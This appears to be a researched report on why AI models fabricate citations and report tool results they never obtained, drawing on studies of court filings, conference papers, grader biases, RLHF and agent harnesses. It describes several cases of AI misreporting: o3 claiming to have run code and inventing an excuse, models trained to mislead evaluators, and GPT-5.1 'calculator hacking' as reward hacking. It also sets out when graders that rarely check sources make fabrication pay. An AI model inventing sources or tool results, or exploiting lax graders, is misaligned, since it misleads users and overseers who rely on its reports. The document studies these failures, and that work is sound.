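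Readers may find an invented quotation convincing because the document is real. *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is shaping discourse, contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The book's author acknowledged the errors in May 2026.

### What search tools change

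Search tools should make nonexistent sources rarer. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fictional reference, though its references still contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, turning on search did not consistently help, but they accessed the models through a third-party service, which may not have activated the companies' full search tools.

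A model that uses search can still cite a source that doesn't support its claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than citing nonexistent sources, and harder to detect. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Elrod describes a similar change in court filings, where false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases now often replace fake cases. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 fabricated quotations, 15 attributed to court decisions and one to the opposing side's brief. It also cited a decision as reversing a penalty when that decision had upheld it. The lawyer said she had used AI only to organise and shorten her text, but the court concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief, and fined her $2,500.

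To find such errors, a reader has to open the decision and look for the quoted words, because a search for the case will succeed. Even lawyers who know about an error may not do this. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

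Internet searches can also lead people to fictional sources. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Once a paper cites a nonexistent work, Google Scholar may list that work as a citation, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Bienz and colleagues traced one fictional conference paper to ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work. Someone had uploaded an unfinished text there under the same title, with empty figures and bulleted lists instead of paragraphs. They uploaded it on the day of the submission deadline for the paper that cited it.

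### Fake references in published research

In the largest study of published references, Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title and measured the share they could not find. Some titles had always been impossible to find, because of obscure sources or errors in reading the text, but the share was stable until late 2022. The researchers therefore counted only the increase since then as hallucinated.

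By August 2025, the estimated share of hallucinated references was 0.39% on arXiv, which hosts preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, a preprint site for biology, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers. On SSRN, which covers social science and law, it was 1.91%. If the trends continued to the end of the year, these four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

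This method cannot show that a model wrote any particular reference. The link to AI is still fairly strong, because the rate was higher in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. The total is more likely to be too low than too high, since the search didn't count real titles with invented authors or journals. Most of the increase came from papers with a few bad references each, rather than from a small number of papers full of them.

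Studies of individual conferences are smaller, but they allow researchers to check suspicious references by hand:

| Papers examined | Papers with a faulty reference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2024 | 0.89% on average | Xu and colleagues |
| The same conferences, 2025 | 1.61% | Xu and colleagues |
| Four supercomputing conferences, 2021 | None | Bienz and colleagues |
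| The same conferences, 2025 | 13 of 353 (3.7%) | Bienz and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers | 53 of 4,841 (1.1%) | *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different definitions. Xu and colleagues, for example, included real papers cited with badly wrong titles, which made up 136 of their 739 invalid references. They also found untraceable references from before ChatGPT, including a 2022 security paper's citation of a conference presentation that does not appear in the conference's proceedings. People can make such errors on their own, but the rise in 2025 is hard to explain without AI.

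Other conferences show the same trend. Sakai and colleagues found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent. At SIGCSE, a computing education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* counted 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

The rate may be much higher before peer review. Bienz and colleagues cite an investigation of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another major machine learning conference, which found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them. Reviewers and moderators remove some of these papers, but often for other reasons. Each affected NeurIPS paper had passed three to five reviewers. Zhao and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

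### Fake references in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712. Most cases involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

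The database includes real decisions that were misrepresented as well as invented ones. Its entry for one British immigration case lists one fabricated precedent and four real ones that a lawyer misrepresented. The database only includes cases where a court noticed the error and mentioned it in a decision, so it cannot show what share of all filings is affected.

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider the overall number very high.

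Delays in finding cases may explain some of the decline. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database contained only about 712 at the end of December 2025. So Charlotin has probably added more than 200 older cases since then, and may add more from recent quarters too. A shift from fake cases to false quotations could also reduce the count, because judges are less likely to notice a false quotation.

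### Why fake references get through

The number of fake references in papers and filings depends on how much people use models and how carefully they check the output, as well as on how often models invent references. Suppose that 5% of the references in a collection of papers come from a model that invents one in five, and that authors catch half of the fake ones. Then 0.5% of the published references will be fake. If authors take twice as many references from the same model, that rate doubles. Fake references can therefore become more common in published work even while models improve.

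Many researchers do little to check references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 respondents said they copied reference data without checking it, and 13 of 75 AI users said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. Of 30 reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample was small, and respondents may be less careful than they reported.

Warnings help only to a limited extent. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students about ChatGPT's weaknesses before giving them tasks to do with it. A warning that it summarises academic sources inaccurately led students to check its summaries more often. A similar warning about complex math had no significant effect. Some students said they trusted AI with math, and some said they had too little time to check.

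## Do people and automated graders reward signs of authority when they are false?

The reward account depends on the claims that graders give higher scores to answers with signs of support, even false ones, and that training on these scores makes models fabricate more. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least for human graders. The second is harder to test because post-training changes many things about a model at once.

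### What users prefer

Search Arena was a public website where people could question AI models that searched the web. Each user saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and could vote for the better one. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the votes to estimate which features help an answer win.

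The researchers used Bradley-Terry regression, which has the same formula as the preference models in RLHF but scores each AI model instead of each answer. They added terms for differences between the two answers, such as length or number of citations. A positive coefficient means that when two models have equal scores, the answer with more of that feature tends to win. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

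The researchers then examined whether the cited pages supported the answers. For about 780 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, read the page cited for each claim and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit lead in supporting citations would give an answer a 57.1% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival, compared with 56.8% for the same lead in irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

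These are correlations, and voters may have been responding to something else, such as the extra detail in answers that make more claims and so have room for more citations of every kind. The irrelevant citations also included links to loosely related pages and citations for claims that differed slightly from the source, which are easier to overlook than a complete mismatch. The models were citing pages they had found on the web, not inventing them, though a voter who doesn't open the link wouldn't see the difference.

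A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that citations themselves increase trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a website ten questions of their own and receive short answers from ChatGPT. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either search results relevant to the answer or random links from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

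Ding and colleagues report that citations increased participants' trust in answers even when the citations were random, although relevant ones increased it more. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), even though hovering over a link to see its address counted as checking. Random citations did not seem to increase trust when participants checked them. Those answers had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who check citations may be more sceptical to begin with, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

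### Automated graders

Automated graders give most of the scores in training, so their preferences may matter more than users'. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists authority bias among the faults of language models used as judges, and defines it as giving more credibility to statements by authority figures regardless of the evidence. Its test adds a fake citation to the worse of two answers. An unbiased judge would still choose the better one.

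*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) makes the test harder. A language model adds one or two fake citations and some academic jargon to a wrong answer, without changing what it claims. The correct answer is rewritten in casual or hesitant language, without formatting. If a judge then prefers the wrong answer, the cause could be the citations, the jargon or the weaker presentation of the correct answer.

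At least one automated judge did not reward references. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes attempts to raise an answer's score by adding references from reputable sources. These failed with GPT-4o mini as the judge, even when the researchers chose five to seven references to match answers written by GPT-4. The judge's output often described the references as unnecessary and gave them as a reason for a lower score. The references were all real, but a judge that gives no credit for real references is unlikely to give any for fake ones that look the same.

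Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how an attached citation changes a model's judgment of a claim. They attached either a real or an invented citation to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, which gave 220,564 prompts. Seven models responded, and another model marked the responses against the correct answers.

Averaged over true and false claims, citations of either kind increased errors in all seven models. Adding invented citations to true claims raised the error rate by 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, the smallest increase, and by 22.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest. Khurana and colleagues attribute this to authority pressure, but that explanation fits poorly, because a model that deferred to the citation would have accepted the true claim. The prestige of the journal also made no consistent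 difference.

When claims were false, invented citations increased errors by up to 4.6 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and had no clear effect on DeepSeek V3.2. But they lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini by between 6.5 and 13.9 points. Invented citations thus made these three models worse on true claims and better on false ones, as one would expect if an unfamiliar citation made them more likely to reject any claim that came with it.

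The result for Claude is less certain than the one for Llama. The study sometimes compares error rates with those for all uncited claims and sometimes only with those for uncited claims of the same kind. If the comparison here is with all uncited claims, Claude's error rate on false claims would be about 18% with an invented citation, slightly above the 17% without one.

General-purpose models judge citations inconsistently, and some count them against an answer. A preference model could behave differently because it is trained on human votes and may learn the voters' preference for citations.

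### When a false signal pays

A simple model shows how often a grader has to check sources to make fabrication unprofitable. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that adding a false source to an answer raises its score by b if the grader does not check it, and lowers the score by c if the grader checks and catches it. If the probability of checking is q, the average change in score is

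b(1 − q) − qc

If b is the bonus for an unchecked false source, c is the penalty for one that is checked, and q is the chance of a check, a false source raises the expected score when b(1 − q) is greater than qc, or equivalently when q is less than b/(b + c). With b = 0.2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. Fabrication then gains 0.08 points on average if the grader checks one source in ten (0.2 × 0.9 − 0.1), and loses 0.10 points if the grader checks one in four (0.2 × 0.75 − 0.25).

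A larger penalty can make up for rare checks. With c = 5, the threshold falls below 4%. But if c is zero, a false source benefits the model unless the grader checks every time. The penalty was close to zero in the trust experiment. Participants checked about 10% of the answers with citations, and when they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one without a citation. An invented source might reduce trust more than a misplaced link, but the experiment did not test this.

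The benefit b also depends on the grader. It is zero if the grader checks only whether the final answer is right. If the grader rewards sources, a real source also earns b, without the risk of a penalty. The incentive to fabricate is therefore strongest when the model has no real source.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned higher scores, so the model does not need to calculate any of this. The value of q also varies between fabrications, because a preference model that cannot look anything up can still mark down a source that looks wrong. Training against it should therefore favour convincing fabrications over clumsy ones, whether or not it makes fabrication more common.

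### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something similar in an early experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and tested whether people could tell when the models were wrong.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for accurate judgments.

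The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a general-purpose site where people compare AI answers, and the other on human judgments of arguments in the same kind of task. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

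| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

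Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. When models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in no less effort after RLHF than before, using the full three minutes in the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

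A control with a better reward suggests that reinforcement learning itself was not the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers, correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. The control is an imperfect match for the reading task because its reward ignored the argument. The reward therefore did not favor persuasive arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

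In the reading task, the models fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF. The fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before RLHF and became more convincing after it. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics supported the answer. This shows that RLHF can make fabrications more persuasive, but the study did not count them, so it does not show whether they became more frequent.

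*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted unsupported claims before and after RLHF, though not citations. The models acted as shopping assistants for a user who wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the models knew about the cheapest product. When Llama-3-8B had no information about whether that product had the feature, it said the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

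This is close to fabrication, because the assistant asserted facts it had no evidence for. The conditions encouraged this, since the assistant was trained for users' immediate satisfaction and users could see only the products' prices, so they had almost no chance of catching a false claim. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating.

The effect was weaker outside the shop. Another model counted unverified claims, meaning confident assertions without evidence. Liang and colleagues report that these increased by 55.6% in the shop, 9.4% in a broader set of advisory tasks and 4.2% in political ones. The category is also subjective, since people who applied the study's labels to the same texts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

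### Persuasion and accuracy

A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested whether making models more persuasive makes them less accurate. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. The researchers measured opinions before and after the conversations. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, mostly with a language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

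One method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive. With two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. A second method, training the same models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, had no significant effect on persuasion and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points.

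Larger losses of accuracy came with changes to the model version and its instructions. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published what it changed in training, so the cause is unclear. When the researchers told the March version to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

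False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, but once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no further difference. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

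Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion. A model that makes more than 25 claims in a conversation, as GPT-4o did when told to use facts, may run short of accurate ones. This suggests a modest version of the reward account, in which graders reward the amount of evidence and the model makes up evidence it lacks.

The reward model in this study chose among finished replies and did not change the chatbot's parameters. The result therefore shows which replies a reward for persuasion selects, but not what a model would learn from that reward over many rounds of training.

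### Does preference training increase fabrication?

People's liking for citations does not prove that training on their preferences makes models invent more of them. Preference training can change how models cite. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) reports that training five models on people's choices about what needs a citation improved their agreement with people by 5.76% on average, but the experiment did not measure fabrication.

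*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Naboulsi compared versions of three models, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, saved at four stages: before post-training (the base model), after imitation of example answers, after preference training, and at the end of post-training. Each version answered 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. Some questions concerned well-known publications, some concerned obscure ones, and some asked for work that does not exist.

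A program looked up the citations in several databases, and a language model with web search reviewed most of those the databases could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one citation was invented or did not support the claim. On questions about obscure publications, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training.

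Fabrication rose steeply when the models learned to imitate example answers, and then levelled off. The imitation stage involves no score, so the reward account does not explain most of the increase. Preference training did raise the number of citations per answer, as the reward account predicts, by between 53% and 75% depending on the series. Because the measure of fabrication counts answers with at least one bad citation, it would miss an answer that went from one invented source to three.

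The low rate for base models is also partly due to how often they gave no citations at all, so they were not necessarily more careful about the truth. Only 5% of answers from one base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from the finished version.

Naboulsi found the clearest difference when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. The fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in models that had been through any post-training, and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect. One would expect these results if models had learned to please a grader who counts sources, but also if they had learned to follow instructions and try to supply two citations whether or not they know any.

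Before collecting the data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure publications. This pattern might have helped to separate the effect of lack of knowledge from that of reward, but it was not significant. He also trained a simple preference model on visible features of citations, without labels showing which ones were real. It ranked answers from post-trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows that a grader who counts sources would favour such models, but not that their developers used such a grader. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

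Rewarding models for citing real sources might also lead them to invent fake ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, found that 2026 models from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi series and Qwen cited far more than their 2025 predecessors and gave more fake references per answer in every comparison. The proposed explanation is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so when the tools are missing, the models keep citing and invent what they would have looked up. The study did not test this, and the newer models also differed from the older ones in size and training data.

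To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the reward. They could train three copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different grader, and compare how often each copy invents a source. One grader would count citations, another would look them up and the third would ignore them. Researchers do not appear to have published such an experiment for citations, although a reward fault that caused false searches by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 is related evidence from a released model. Existing studies measure either the graders' preferences or the effects of post-training as a whole, and in the best of them, most of the increase in fabricated citations came before preference training began.

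## Why do models report tool results they never obtained?

Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested an early version without tools, so the model could not run code. When a tester asked for a large random prime number, o3 supplied one and reported that it had run a program to check that the number was prime. The tester pointed out that it was not. o3 replied that it had miscopied the number from a terminal window and could not recover the original because it had closed the program.

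Nobody can recognise a large prime by looking at it. Roughly one in 115 odd numbers with about 100 digits is prime, and finding out which ones are requires exact arithmetic on very long numbers. The model's claim to have run a test was therefore the main reason to trust its answer.

Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues published the conversation in Transluce's report *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). They write that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests". It also defended these claims at length when users questioned them. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat, sometimes naming the machine, such as a 2021 MacBook Pro. Transluce was looking for false claims, so this count does not indicate how often ordinary users would have encountered one.

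OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, made similar claims. Transluce found such claims more common in these models and o3 than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not write a long chain of thought before answering. Transluce therefore looked for causes in how OpenAI trains and runs its reasoning models.

### Transluce's explanations

One hypothesis is that outcome-based reinforcement learning encourages guessing, because it rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. Imagining what a program would probably print may also help a model solve some training problems. If so, training would strengthen the habit of relying on imagined output, which would lead to false reports when that output is wrong.

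Some later evidence indirectly supports this hypothesis. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its designers did not intend. That category is much broader than false tool reports. A reward for correct answers also explains the guess better than it explains the story about a program, because o3 could have presented the same number as a guess and had the same chance of being right.

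Another hypothesis is a mismatch between training and testing. If OpenAI trained o3 mostly with its tools switched on, the model would have learned to answer questions like this one by writing a program, running it and reporting the result. Without tools, it could still write the report even though it couldn't run the program. *ResearchMath-14K* proposed much the same explanation for the extra fake references that newer models gave when they had no search tool. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with tools always available and another with tools available only half the time, then comparing their false reports when the tools are missing.

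Transluce's remaining hypothesis is that reasoning models may describe tool use that never happened because they no longer have access to their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models write a chain of thought before each answer, but the system removes it before the next turn. If the user then asks how the model found a number it gave earlier, the model has to produce an explanation from the answer alone, and a description of running a program is a plausible one.

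This could explain the story about the terminal window, which o3 told in reply to a follow-up question. It cannot explain o3's first claim to have tested the number, because o3's reasoning was still available when it wrote that claim. A combination of causes is therefore more likely than any single one. None of these hypotheses settles whether o3 was lying, which depends on what it internally represented as true when it wrote the claims.

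### Older chatbots and impossible requests

Language models falsely reported running code before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. In the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues studied, the free chatbot gave a user two false solutions to a number puzzle and presented them as the output of a program. Those conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, when the chatbot used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training for reasoning may make such reports more common, but they can occur without it. They can also occur without discarded chains of thought, since these models had none. Habits from tool use are harder to rule out as a cause, because OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter in ChatGPT during 2023.

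Users' requests may be part of the cause. O'Brien and colleagues found 84 programming conversations in which the user asked the chatbot to run code, and 221 in which the user expected it to read something on the internet. One user wrote, "can you run the above code and test if it works". The question assumes an ability the chatbot lacked. In most text where someone asks this of a person who can do it, a result follows. To reply honestly, the chatbot has to reject the assumption before dealing with the request.

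Sometimes the chatbot accepted the assumption without saying so. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The chatbot could not open the link, but it wrote a program that used columns called Month, Day and Hour. The file had a single column for the date and time instead. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and that those columns existed, without mentioning that it had guessed their names.

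The same approach worked for a well-known dataset about the passengers of the *Titanic*. The chatbot used the dataset's real column names, which it had probably seen many times in training. Similarly, models did better with citations in literature they had probably seen more of. This fits the plausible completion account. A user could not have told from the two programs that the chatbot had remembered the column names in one and guessed them in the other.

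### Tools that fail without an error message

*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, by Sethi and colleagues, tests what models do when they have a tool but it fails. Each of the 1,024 questions asked for a value from the records of a fictional company or institution, such as a bank account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. Models could not know these values from training, and the harness forced them to call the tool. The tool returned unusable data, and returned the same data on any retry.

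The tools failed in eight ways. In two, the tool returned an error, either a server fault or a timeout. In the other six, it returned a success status but no usable value. For example, it might return the status "ok" with the string "#Zx!!" where the balance should be.

Another model then judged each response. It counted a response as dishonest if the response stated a value without a warning or declined to answer for an invented reason. The main analysis covers 688 questions about information the tool was supposed to provide. It uses one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under several sets of instructions. The table compares a neutral prompt with one that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

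| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses, neutral prompt | Dishonest responses, told to use the tool's value |
|---|---|---|
| "Success", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "Success", corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "Success", outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "Success", needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "Success", empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| "Success", response cut off | 8.1% | 3.5% |
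| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Each percentage is based on 86 questions. Under the second prompt, the model gave no dishonest responses to the 172 questions where the tool reported an error. A true rate of up to about 1.7% could produce that result by chance, but the rate for the other failures was much higher.

The highest figures probably overstate how often the model invented a value. Sethi and colleagues count reporting a balance of "$4,182.30" or "#Zx!!" as fabrication, and the published rates combine the two kinds of answer. With "#Zx!!", the model has repeated a real but useless result, and most readers would notice that something was wrong. The rates are highest for redacted and corrupted values, where the tool returned something the model could repeat. When the tool's response was empty, cut off or missing the needed field, the rates under the second prompt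 were between 3.5% and 14.0%. Those cases are a better guide to invention, although they may include answers that treat missing data as zero.

This pattern counts against the idea that models generally hide failures to please the user. A made-up balance would look just as helpful after a timeout as after an empty result, but the model almost always admitted the timeout. The plausible completion account fits better, because an error message usually precedes a statement that something went wrong, while a successful result usually precedes an answer. The reward account could still explain the pattern if developers train models to report explicit errors but seldom train them on failures that look like successes. Sethi and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not test this.

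Across all the questions, telling the model to rely on the tool also raised the share of dishonest responses, from 10.2% under the neutral prompt to 14.1%. Three other models fabricated more with this instruction, by 6 to 17 percentage points. This wording implies that the tool has returned a value, much as the programmers' questions implied that the chatbot could run code. Making the instruction stricter did not increase dishonesty further, so pressure alone does not explain the effect. Adding an instruction to state whether retrieval had succeeded reduced dishonest responses to 0.9%, which suggests that the model could usually recognise the failure when prompted to check.

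Developers who use ready-made software for building agents may not notice the problem. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for what the model should do if a tool failed. When they tested the prompt from one of these frameworks, CrewAI, using a slightly different procedure, 24.7% of responses were dishonest.

The tools in this experiment were simple stand-ins, and real tools may fail in different proportions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) have seen a similar connection in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, and they include such failures when they simulate coding agents.

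### Tools that never run

A model can also report a result because the harness did not run the tool the model requested. Gurram tested 13 models as agents that could look up the weather, manage a calendar, consult medical records or shop. The share of runs with an invented tool result ranged from none for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, an open-weight model. These are minimum estimates because the program that identified fabrications, though usually right when it flagged one, missed about a third of those that a language model found.

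This harness ended a task without running the tool if the model requested the tool and then gave a final answer in the same output, without waiting for the result. That happened in almost all the runs in which a commercial model used no tool. The requests were genuine, and a different harness would have carried them out and given the model a chance to replace its guess with the real result.

Treating the rates as fixed properties of the models is therefore misleading. Qwen2.5-14B used a tool in 61% of its runs with this harness, but in 93.5% when it could make tool calls in a dedicated format. Across the 13 models, those that used tools least often tended to fabricate most.

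The harness is only part of the explanation, because models behaved differently when no tool ran. GPT-4.1 mini presented an invented result in 28 of 30 such cases and GPT-4o mini in 29 of 120, according to the language model that checked these runs. An answer did not count as fabricated if the model refused, gave only placeholders or only said what it intended to do. GPT-4o mini therefore made the same formatting mistake much more often than GPT-4.1 mini, but was much less likely to invent a result when it did.

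The main experiment used simulated tools, which might have affected the models' behaviour. In a smaller test, four OpenAI models each attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Text prediction is a natural explanation for writing ahead. The prompt sets out a pattern of actions, results and answers, and a model that continues the pattern will eventually write the answer. Hugging Face's lesson on agents showed the same thing with a single weather request. Post-training can teach a model to stop and wait, but apparently had not done so reliably for this format. This fault is probably less common now, because the newest of the 13 models date from 2025 and many current systems use dedicated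 tool calls.

### Graders that accept invented results

Gurram's study also shows how a grader could accidentally reward an invented result. The benchmark's reference answers described the tasks, with phrases such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", instead of giving the right answers. A simple scoring program marked an answer correct if it contained certain words from the description, so an answer with an invented temperature for Mumbai could pass.

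By this measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 63.4% of 306 tasks correctly. Gurram then wrote a stricter program that checked which tools had run, with what inputs, and whether the values in the answer matched the tools' results. It accepted only 5.6% of the same answers. Gemini had used no tool in 94% of these tasks.

People made similar mistakes when given the same descriptions. Three annotators judged 100 answers, and their majority verdict differed from the strict program's on 18 of the 85 answers it could check. In eight of those 18 cases, the annotators had accepted a plausible result from an agent that had not used a tool. Gurram compared all 18 answers with the correct tool outputs, which supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two cases were ambiguous.

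These graders evaluated finished models rather than training them. But if a developer used similar graders for reinforcement learning, an agent could earn nearly as much reward for inventing a result as for looking it up, and inventing it would avoid the risk of the tool failing. Outcome-based rewards would prevent this only if the grader had the right answer or could check a record of the agent's actions.

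### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, is the clearest documented case of a faulty reward leading a model to misrepresent what it had done. The model sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues classify this as a new form of reward hacking, and say it is the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 series releases they studied.

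OpenAI explained in a December 2025 blog post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, that a training fault had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, likewise write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially as if it were a calculator".

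OpenAI has not published the details of the fault, but a grader might add a bonus whenever the model uses the web, because answers based on sources tend to be better. If the grader does not check what the model looked up, a trivial sum earns the same bonus as a careful search. In the earlier calculation, the bonus for a false signal is b and the probability of checking, q, is zero, so the expected gain is b every time. Reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour more frequent, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

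This kind of fabrication is unusual because the tool call is real. Someone who saw only that the model had used its browser would probably assume that the answer drew on web pages. They would have to look at what the model had entered to discover that it did not. A check that counted tool calls would support the false claim or appearance of a search.

Several facts support OpenAI's explanation. Only the company has access to its training records. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and not with GPT-5. It also seems to come from the model rather than from particular users. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of people's conversations with older chatbots from 2023 and 2024 and had GPT-5.1 write a new reply to each. Calculator hacking occurred at a similar rate in these replies and in actual use.

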